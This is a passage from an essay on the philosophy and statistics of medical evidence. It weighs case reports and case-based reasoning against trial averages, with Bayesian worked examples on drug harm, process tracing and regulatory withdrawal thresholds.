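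The trade groups PhRMA and BIO worried that requiring so much justification and paperwork would discourage companies from using Bayesian methods. PhRMA's objection is reasonable for priors designed to add almost no information, which need little justification. It is weaker for priors that borrow from earlier trials, because a company that didn't have to justify its choice could pick trials that make a weak result look convincing.

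## Case-based reasoning as an account of medical knowledge

Partial pooling treats a patient's results as a small sample to combine with other people's. Some doctors and philosophers object that this leaves out much of what medicine learns from cases. They argue that cases reveal things nobody was looking for, and that reasoning from one case to another is a distinct style of thought. They also argue that causes act in individuals while averages only summarise their effects, and that good clinical judgement uses knowledge that no ranking of evidence can include.

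### Finding what nobody was looking for

In December 1961 the *Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he had recently seen severe ones in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. He asked whether readers had seen the same thing. In Germany the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had independently begun to suspect the drug. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children, and no study then under way was designed to detect the harm.

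Case reports also revealed the harm done by practolol, the first licensed beta-blocker to act selectively on the heart. In the mid-1970s the London eye specialist Peter Wright described patients in the *British Medical Journal* who had developed dry, scarred eyes and an unusual rash. This combination was so rare that a few cases were enough to alert doctors to the danger, and the manufacturer soon withdrew the drug from general use.

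Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, compares case reports to a diagnostic test with high sensitivity and lower specificity, because they are good at detecting something new but also produce false alarms. He adds that a case report usually has a "mental" control group, since a doctor is surprised only if she has some idea of what normally happens. McBride's letter fits this description well because it includes the background rate.

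The sensitivity depends on the size of the effect. Suppose McBride had seen 20 exposed babies, four of them with abnormalities. At a background rate of 1.5%, four or more would occur by chance in about one in 5,000 such groups. But if thalidomide had only doubled the rate to 3%, the average number of affected babies in a group that size would have risen from 0.3 to 0.6, and he would probably have noticed nothing. Vandenbroucke accepts that doctors won't spontaneously detect small increases in risk, especially for common diseases. He takes a rough "rule of four" from research on workplace poisons. To detect a hazard, a single doctor or agency needs to see about four cases in a short time, and the risk must be at least four times the normal one.

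Even a striking cluster of cases can occur by chance. If a doctor normally sees a certain disease once in ten years, the chance of seeing four cases in one year is about 1 in 260,000. But if 100,000 doctors each watch for 100 such diseases, about 38 such clusters will occur by chance each year.

False leads can also last a long time. In 1888, Paul Ehrlich first described aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in a young pregnant woman, and pregnancy stayed on the list of possible causes for more than a century. Vandenbroucke and three colleagues eventually questioned the link. There were fewer reports than expected given how many women had been pregnant since 1888, and in several reported cases the disease neither improved when the pregnancy ended nor returned with the next one.

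Vandenbroucke calls the record of case reports "amazingly good" because 35 of the 47 anecdotal reports in Venning's study proved correct. This is too generous. Venning accepted most of the 35 because the original evidence was already convincing.

Most case reports also have little visible influence. Ankeny (2020), in *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports*, found 108,348 reports published between 1997 and 2017, of which just over 30% had never been cited. In a second search, only 98 of 102,195 were among the most cited 1% of papers in their field, about a tenth of the share expected for papers in general. Ankeny defends the practice by arguing that doctors publish details whose use isn't yet clear so that others can return to them when a similar illness appears. A report on three deaths from a new strain of bird flu in China, for instance, was cited 1,247 times. Citation counts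 also don't show how often a doctor reads a report and recognises the same illness in her own patient. But these details are useful only if people can find them, and Ankeny acknowledges that the lack of a standard format has made searching difficult.

Defenders of case reports and defenders of trials disagree less here than they might seem to. Vandenbroucke agrees that randomised trials should rank highest for the final evaluation of treatments, but he objects to using the same ranking to decide what is worth noticing.

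### Reasoning from one case to another

The philosopher Ian Hacking listed six styles of scientific reasoning, including experiment, classification and statistics. In *If p, then what?* (1996), the historian John Forrester proposed a seventh, "reasoning in cases", which he found in psychoanalysis, law, medicine and moral theology.

Aristotle held that there can be no science of the individual, since medicine studies what cures a class of patients and not what cures Socrates. Forrester answers with John Stuart Mill's argument that we believe all men are mortal only because we know of many particular men who died. For Mill, the general statement is a kind of shorthand for those cases, so when we conclude that Socrates will die, we are reasoning from the earlier deaths to his. Mill gives the example of a village woman who recommends a remedy for a neighbour's child because it worked for her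 own child, Lucy.

Forrester also draws on Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists learn by working through model problems and then treating new problems as versions of them. Law students learn in a similar way. Christopher Langdell introduced teaching by cases at Harvard Law School in the 1870s, and the physiologist Walter Cannon later brought it to Harvard's medical students.

This is a convincing description of how doctors learn, but a weaker defence of Mill's village woman, because one case is a worse guide than many even when it matches the new case perfectly. Suppose 20% of children with a certain illness stay ill for weeks, the rest recover quickly, and nothing distinguishes the two groups beforehand. If she predicts that the neighbour's child's illness will go the way Lucy's did, she will be wrong whenever the two outcomes differ, which is 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).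 If she knew about many children and always predicted a quick recovery, she would be wrong 20% of the time.

Real cases don't match perfectly, so anyone comparing them has to decide which similarities matter. Forrester quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who said that a lawyer leaves out the white hat a client wore when signing a contract because it won't affect the court's decision. A doctor also needs to know which of a patient's features can be ignored in the same way, and she can learn this only from other patients or from knowledge of how the body works. Mill's shorthand saves memory, but it also records which differences have turned out not to matter.

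The comparison with law is also limited because a court's earlier decision is itself a reason to decide a similar case the same way, while one patient's recovery on a drug has no such authority for the next patient.

In an earlier paper, *The Overlooked Role of Cases in Causal Attribution in Medicine*, Ankeny makes a more modest claim that avoids most of these problems. She accepts that a single report gives many details without showing which of them explain the outcome. On her account, doctors find causes by bringing several cases together and deriving testable predictions, which makes reasoning from cases an early stage of comparing groups.

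### Does causation happen only in individuals?

"Aspirin relieves headaches" is a general causal claim, and "this aspirin relieved Ann's headache" is a singular one. Benzi argues in *Models of Medical Reasoning* that medicine needs singular claims as well as general ones. Diagnosis, for example, needs singular claims because the doctor wants to know what is making a particular patient ill.

Philosophers disagree about whether general or single-case causal claims are more basic. On the view usually credited to David Hume, causation is just one kind of event regularly following another, so the aspirin caused Ann's relief only if her case belongs to a general pattern. Causal singularists hold that the general claim is true because of what aspirin does in Ann and other individuals. The philosopher Rani Lill Anjum defends this view and thinks of causes as tendencies that other factors can strengthen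 or block. The physiotherapist Roger Kerry adds that a Humean account would prevent doctors from applying general findings to single patients, which is the main purpose of evidence-based practice.

An example from Germund Hesslow shows why singularists distrust averages. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots too. Suppose the pill causes three clots and prevents three among 10,000 women. The average treatment effect is zero, although the pill changed the outcome for six women.

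The singularists are right that the average depends on the individuals, but this doesn't make individual effects easier to discover. A doctor who examined one of the women with a clot could not tell whether the pill had caused it. The overall average hid the pill's tendency to cause clots, but a researcher could discover it by comparing users and non-users among women who would not become pregnant even without the pill.

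In 2018 Anjum, Copeland and Rocca published *Medical scientists and philosophers worldwide appeal to EBM to expand the notion of "evidence"*, a statement with 42 signatories, including Vandenbroucke, Cartwright, Stegenga and Aronson. They say that no single method can uncover everything relevant to causation, and that case reports can "in some cases" provide valuable causal evidence, particularly about rare disorders and unusual patients. Anjum doesn't ask doctors to give up trials, and few statisticians would object to the statement. It is much weaker than the claim that causation is singular, and is compatible with a Humean view of causation.

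### Senn on means and ends

Anjum presented the choice between evidence-based and person-centred medicine as a choice between theories of causation. Senn replied in *Evidence Based or Person-centred?* that the two kinds of medicine are not alternatives, because caring for the individual is an end and evidence is a means to it. A doctor who wants the best for one patient still has to predict how each treatment will affect her, and other people's results may be the best guide.

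His example is a trial that compared a brand-name and a generic version of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, in 26 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer took both versions on separate occasions, and researchers measured how much of the drug reached the blood. They divided the generic's figure by the brand's, so a ratio of 1 means the two were equal. Regulators usually accept ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. Most volunteers were close to 1, but one was near 0.8 and another was above 1.25.

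The researchers repeated the whole comparison, which allowed Senn to check how well the first ratios predicted the second. For 18 of the 26 volunteers, the average of everyone's first ratios was closer to their second ratio than their own first ratio was. The last volunteer's first ratio alone is therefore weak grounds for advising them to avoid the generic.

If the volunteers had no lasting differences and their results followed a bell curve, we would expect the average to be more accurate about 65% of the time, or for 17 of the 26, because a person's own first result adds more chance variation. If lasting differences accounted for half of the variance in the results, we would expect each method to be more accurate for 13 people. The actual figure of 18 therefore fits the idea that the two versions are equivalent for everyone, although 26 people are too few to rule out modest differences.

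Senn grants that this is an extreme example and that effects may vary more in trials of patients. His general point is that even if the drug will affect you differently from the average, that doesn't justify ignoring the average. Anjum had written that one size does not fit all, and Senn answers that a tailor can measure a customer with little error, while a doctor usually can't measure a patient's response as accurately. He recommends a compromise between the patient's data and everyone else's, as in partial pooling.

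Senn also concedes to the critics that the phenytoin trial is not enough on its own. The volunteers were not patients, and blood levels matter only because of their effects on illness. To apply the result, a doctor has to believe that equal blood levels produce equal effects, and that a ratio found in healthy people will also hold in sick ones. These beliefs come from pharmacology and experience.

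### What clinical judgement adds

The physician Mark Tonelli argued in 2006 that medical decisions draw on five kinds of consideration: clinical research, the doctor's experience, knowledge of how the disease works, the patient's goals and values, and features of the health system. In his view none of them always outranks the others, so the doctor must weigh them in each case. He calls this a casuistic model. Casuistry is a method in ethics that settles a difficult case by comparing it with clearer ones. Rubeis and Steger (2017) likewise describe clinical decisions as analogies between the current patient and standard cases.

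Suppose trials show that a blood thinner prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. A woman of 82 with this condition falls often, and she fears a serious bleed more than a stroke. Her fear is a reason to give more weight to the risk of bleeding, but a doctor can't rank it against the trial results because it isn't evidence about what the drug does.

Evidence-based medicine already allows for this. In 1996 David Sackett and his colleagues defined it as combining the best research with clinical expertise and the patient's preferences. The real disagreement is about the doctor's experience and knowledge of disease, which do bear on what the drug will do. If she thinks that frequent falls make a bleed much more likely, she is making a prediction that researchers can compare with what happens to patients who fall. In such comparisons, statistical formulas have usually done at least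 as well as clinicians.

Tonelli's model also makes bad decisions hard to identify. If the weights can change with every patient, a doctor can defend almost any choice by saying that experience counted for more this time. A casuist would reply that the doctor must give reasons other doctors can examine. That helps, but her colleagues may share her mistakes, as doctors did when they bled patients with pneumonia.

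### What a trial leaves out

Deaton and Cartwright (2017), in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, point out that a trial can show an average effect without much prior knowledge of how the treatment works. This is useful when an audience is distrustful, because the result doesn't depend on a theory that someone might reject, but it is a disadvantage for science, which should build on existing knowledge. They want trials to be part of a programme that discovers "why things work" as well as what works.

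Deaton and Cartwright give an example of two schools, and Subramanian, Kim and Christakis (2018) also discuss it in *The “average” treatment effect*. A new teaching method has succeeded on average in a trial, but St Joseph's has tried it and judged it a failure. St Mary's, which has similar pupils, is deciding whether to adopt it. Deaton and Cartwright suggest that St Joseph's experience may be more relevant to St Mary's than the trial's average result.

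Whether this is right depends on how much the schools differ and how noisy their results are. Suppose the method raises scores by 5 points on average but scores at St Joseph's fell by 5, and that the true effects at the two schools have a correlation of 0.8. The best estimate for St Mary's is:

5 + 0.8 × w × (−5 − 5)

Here w is the weight on a school's own data, as in partial pooling. If true effects vary between schools with a standard deviation of 4 points, and chance variation in a single school's result has a standard deviation of 8 points, w is 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2. The estimate is then 3.4 points, so St Mary's should adopt the method. If the two standard deviations are swapped, w is 0.8 and the estimate is −1.4 points, so it should not. Deaton and Cartwright's advice is sound in the second case, but a headteacher needs data from many schools to know which case applies.

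People who stress individual differences can misread averages too. Subramanian and colleagues repeat a claim that the heartburn drug Nexium works for only 1 in 25 people who take it, the kind of misreading Senn criticised.

### When a mechanism is needed

If a trial doesn't show why a treatment works, doctors may wonder whether to believe its result. In *Evidence of effectiveness*, Stegenga describes two camps. One holds that statistical evidence, ideally from trials, is enough to establish that a treatment works. The other also requires evidence of the mechanism, the chain of causes between the treatment and its effect.

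Stegenga uses Bayes' rule to show when each camp is persuasive. Evidence about a mechanism affects the prior probability, so it matters most when it makes the prior very high or very low. The prior that parachutes slow a fall is so high that we can believe it without a trial. The prior is very low for prayers that change the past. One researcher randomly chose some former hospital patients to receive prayers several years after their stay, and found that their stays had gone slightly better than those of the other patients. If this result were 20 times as probable with working prayers as without them, a prior of one in a million would rise to only about 1 in 50,000. The same likelihood ratio would raise a prior of 50% for an ordinary drug to 95%.

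The first camp can point to a trial from the 1980s of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats kill some people after a heart attack, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives, but more patients died on them. Stegenga accepts that reasoning from mechanisms is often unreliable because the human body is so complicated, but he replies that we need to know something about mechanisms even to decide that a prior is neither very high nor very low.

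This supports using evidence about mechanisms but doesn't show that such evidence is always necessary. A doctor could also base a moderate prior on how similar treatments did in past trials, and Stegenga agrees that past statistical evidence affects the prior. For single cases, though, knowledge of a mechanism is often the main reason to expect the next patient to respond the same way, as it was with KJ's gene editing.

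### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists often have to explain an event that happened only once, such as a war or a policy change. One of their methods is process tracing, in which a researcher looks for traces that a proposed cause should have left on the way to its effect. Deaton and Cartwright list it among the methods that can supplement a trial. Stephen Van Evera named its tests in the 1990s, and later writers expressed them in Bayesian terms.

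In a "hoop" test, the evidence is very likely if the hypothesis is true, so a hypothesis that fails is in serious trouble. In a "smoking gun" test, the evidence is very unlikely if the hypothesis is false, so finding it is strong support, but not finding it means little. Here are some invented figures for all four of Van Evera's tests:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if not found |
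|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

Suppose a government drops a planned tax on sugar, and a historian thinks there is a 25% chance that lobbying by drinks companies was the reason. If it was, the companies almost certainly met ministers before the decision, but half of governments that dropped such a tax for other reasons would have held such meetings too. Checking the records for meetings is a hoop test. The probability that lobbying was the reason falls to 3% if the records show no meetings and rises to 39% if they show some.

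The historian then looks for a memo in which a minister says that the lobbying decided the matter. Finding one raises the probability from 39% to 95%. Finding none lowers it only to 31%, since ministers seldom write such things down. These calculations assume that the meetings don't make a memo any more or less likely once we know whether lobbying was the reason.

Doctors use the same kinds of test when they suspect that a drug caused a reaction. The reaction must begin after the patient takes the drug, which is a hoop test. Finding a kidney stone made of the drug is a smoking-gun test. In this sense, a doctor who reasons carefully about one case is applying Bayes' rule informally, without numbers.

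But the figures in the table depend on knowledge from outside the case. To judge that half of governments would have met the companies anyway, the historian has to know something about other governments. A doctor likewise needs to know how often a rash appears in people who haven't taken the drug. Reasoning within a single case still depends on background rates, even if nobody writes them down.

### Combining case reports with other evidence of harm

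Evidence that a drug causes harm is often a mixture of case reports, laboratory findings and studies of patients. In *Epistemology of Causal Inference in Pharmacology*, Landes, Osimani and Poellinger develop a Bayesian scheme for combining such evidence. They start from nine signs of causation that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed in 1965, such as a strong association, a plausible mechanism, and more harm at higher doses.

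The scheme has three levels. The top level is the hypothesis that the drug causes the harm. The middle level consists of indicators of causation, including a relation between dose and harm, a known mechanism, and the drug being taken before the harm occurs. The bottom level consists of the reports, each of which is evidence for or against an indicator. A report counts for less if it is unreliable or comes from patients unlike those in question. In *E-Synthesis*, De Pretis, Landes and Osimani (2019) break reliability down into features such as sample size, blinding, randomisation and who paid for the study.

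Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a drug causes liver damage. If it does, there is an 80% chance that higher doses do more damage, and if it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that a similar pattern exists for some other reason. A good study would report the pattern 90% of the time if it exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for such a report is:

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 4.1

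The report raises the probability from 10% to 31%. If the study were so poor that these rates were 60% and 40%, the ratio would be 1.3 and the probability would rise to only 13%.

The structure also affects how reports combine. A second good report of the same pattern raises the combined ratio to 7.2, but further reports of that pattern cannot raise it above 8 (80% divided by 10%), because even certainty about the pattern would not prove causation. If the second report is instead equally good evidence for a different indicator, such as a mechanism, and the indicators are independent given the hypothesis, the combined ratio is 4.1 × 4.1, or about 17. This raises the probability to 65% instead of 45%. A case report that provides a different kind of evidence can therefore raise the probability more than another large study would.

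Landes and colleagues also ask how probable the harm must be before regulators withdraw a drug. Let A be the loss from withdrawing a drug that doesn't cause the harm, and B the loss from keeping one that does. Withdrawal is the better choice if the probability of causation exceeds:

p* = A ÷ (A + B)

If keeping a harmful drug is nine times as bad as withdrawing a harmless one, the drug should be withdrawn once the probability that it is harmful exceeds 10%. For a sedative that may maim babies when other sedatives are available, keeping a harmful drug might be 99 times as bad, and the threshold would be 1%. This is why a few case reports can justify withdrawing a drug when the same number of recoveries would not justify approving one. *Causal Assessment of Pharmaceutical Treatments* (Osimani and Mignini, 2015) argues, partly for this reason, that the standards of evidence for benefits and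 harms should differ.

### Objections to a Bayesian account of cases

Many of the numbers in these calculations are guesses. De Pretis and colleagues say that some of the probabilities in their scheme are only illustrations, and that the scheme needs much more work before anyone can use it. A small change in a guess can change the result a lot. Suppose the chance of an incriminating memo if lobbying was not the reason is 5% instead of 1%. Finding the memo then raises the probability that lobbying was the reason to 79% instead of 95%.

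In reply to a similar worry about priors, Stegenga says that his argument needs only rough categories, such as "very low" and "moderate", and that facts and theory are often enough to choose between them. This is reasonable for extreme cases, but it doesn't help a regulator whose estimate might be on either side of the threshold. A doctor who refuses to use numbers has the same problem, and her guesses are harder for others to check.

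A list of hypotheses may also leave out the right one, and Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses on the list. Suppose a doctor gives a 5% prior probability to the herb in a capsule causing a severe muscle disease, and 95% to coincidence. Her patient's illness had a 60% chance of happening if the herb causes the disease and a 0.3% chance if it doesn't. She concludes that the herb is 91% likely to be to blame. But she hasn't considered that a poison might have contaminated the batch. If she had given this a 5% prior probability too, with the same 60% chance of producing the illness, the probability for the herb would be 48%.

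Defenders of case reasoning can fairly say that they care most about thinking of explanations, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. We observe something surprising, notice that it would be expected if a certain idea were true, and so have reason to suspect that the idea is true. McBride's letter is a good example, since its main effect was to make other doctors look for similar cases. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a case supports a suspicion, but not the value of forming the suspicion in the first place.

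Bayesian reasoning can still help decide which suspicions to follow up. If checking a suspicion takes one unit of effort and catching a real harm early is worth 50 units, any suspicion with more than a 2% chance of being right is worth checking. A report far too weak to establish a cause can easily exceed that threshold. Yet most of the suspected drug reactions that Loke and colleagues followed had received no detailed evaluation six years later.
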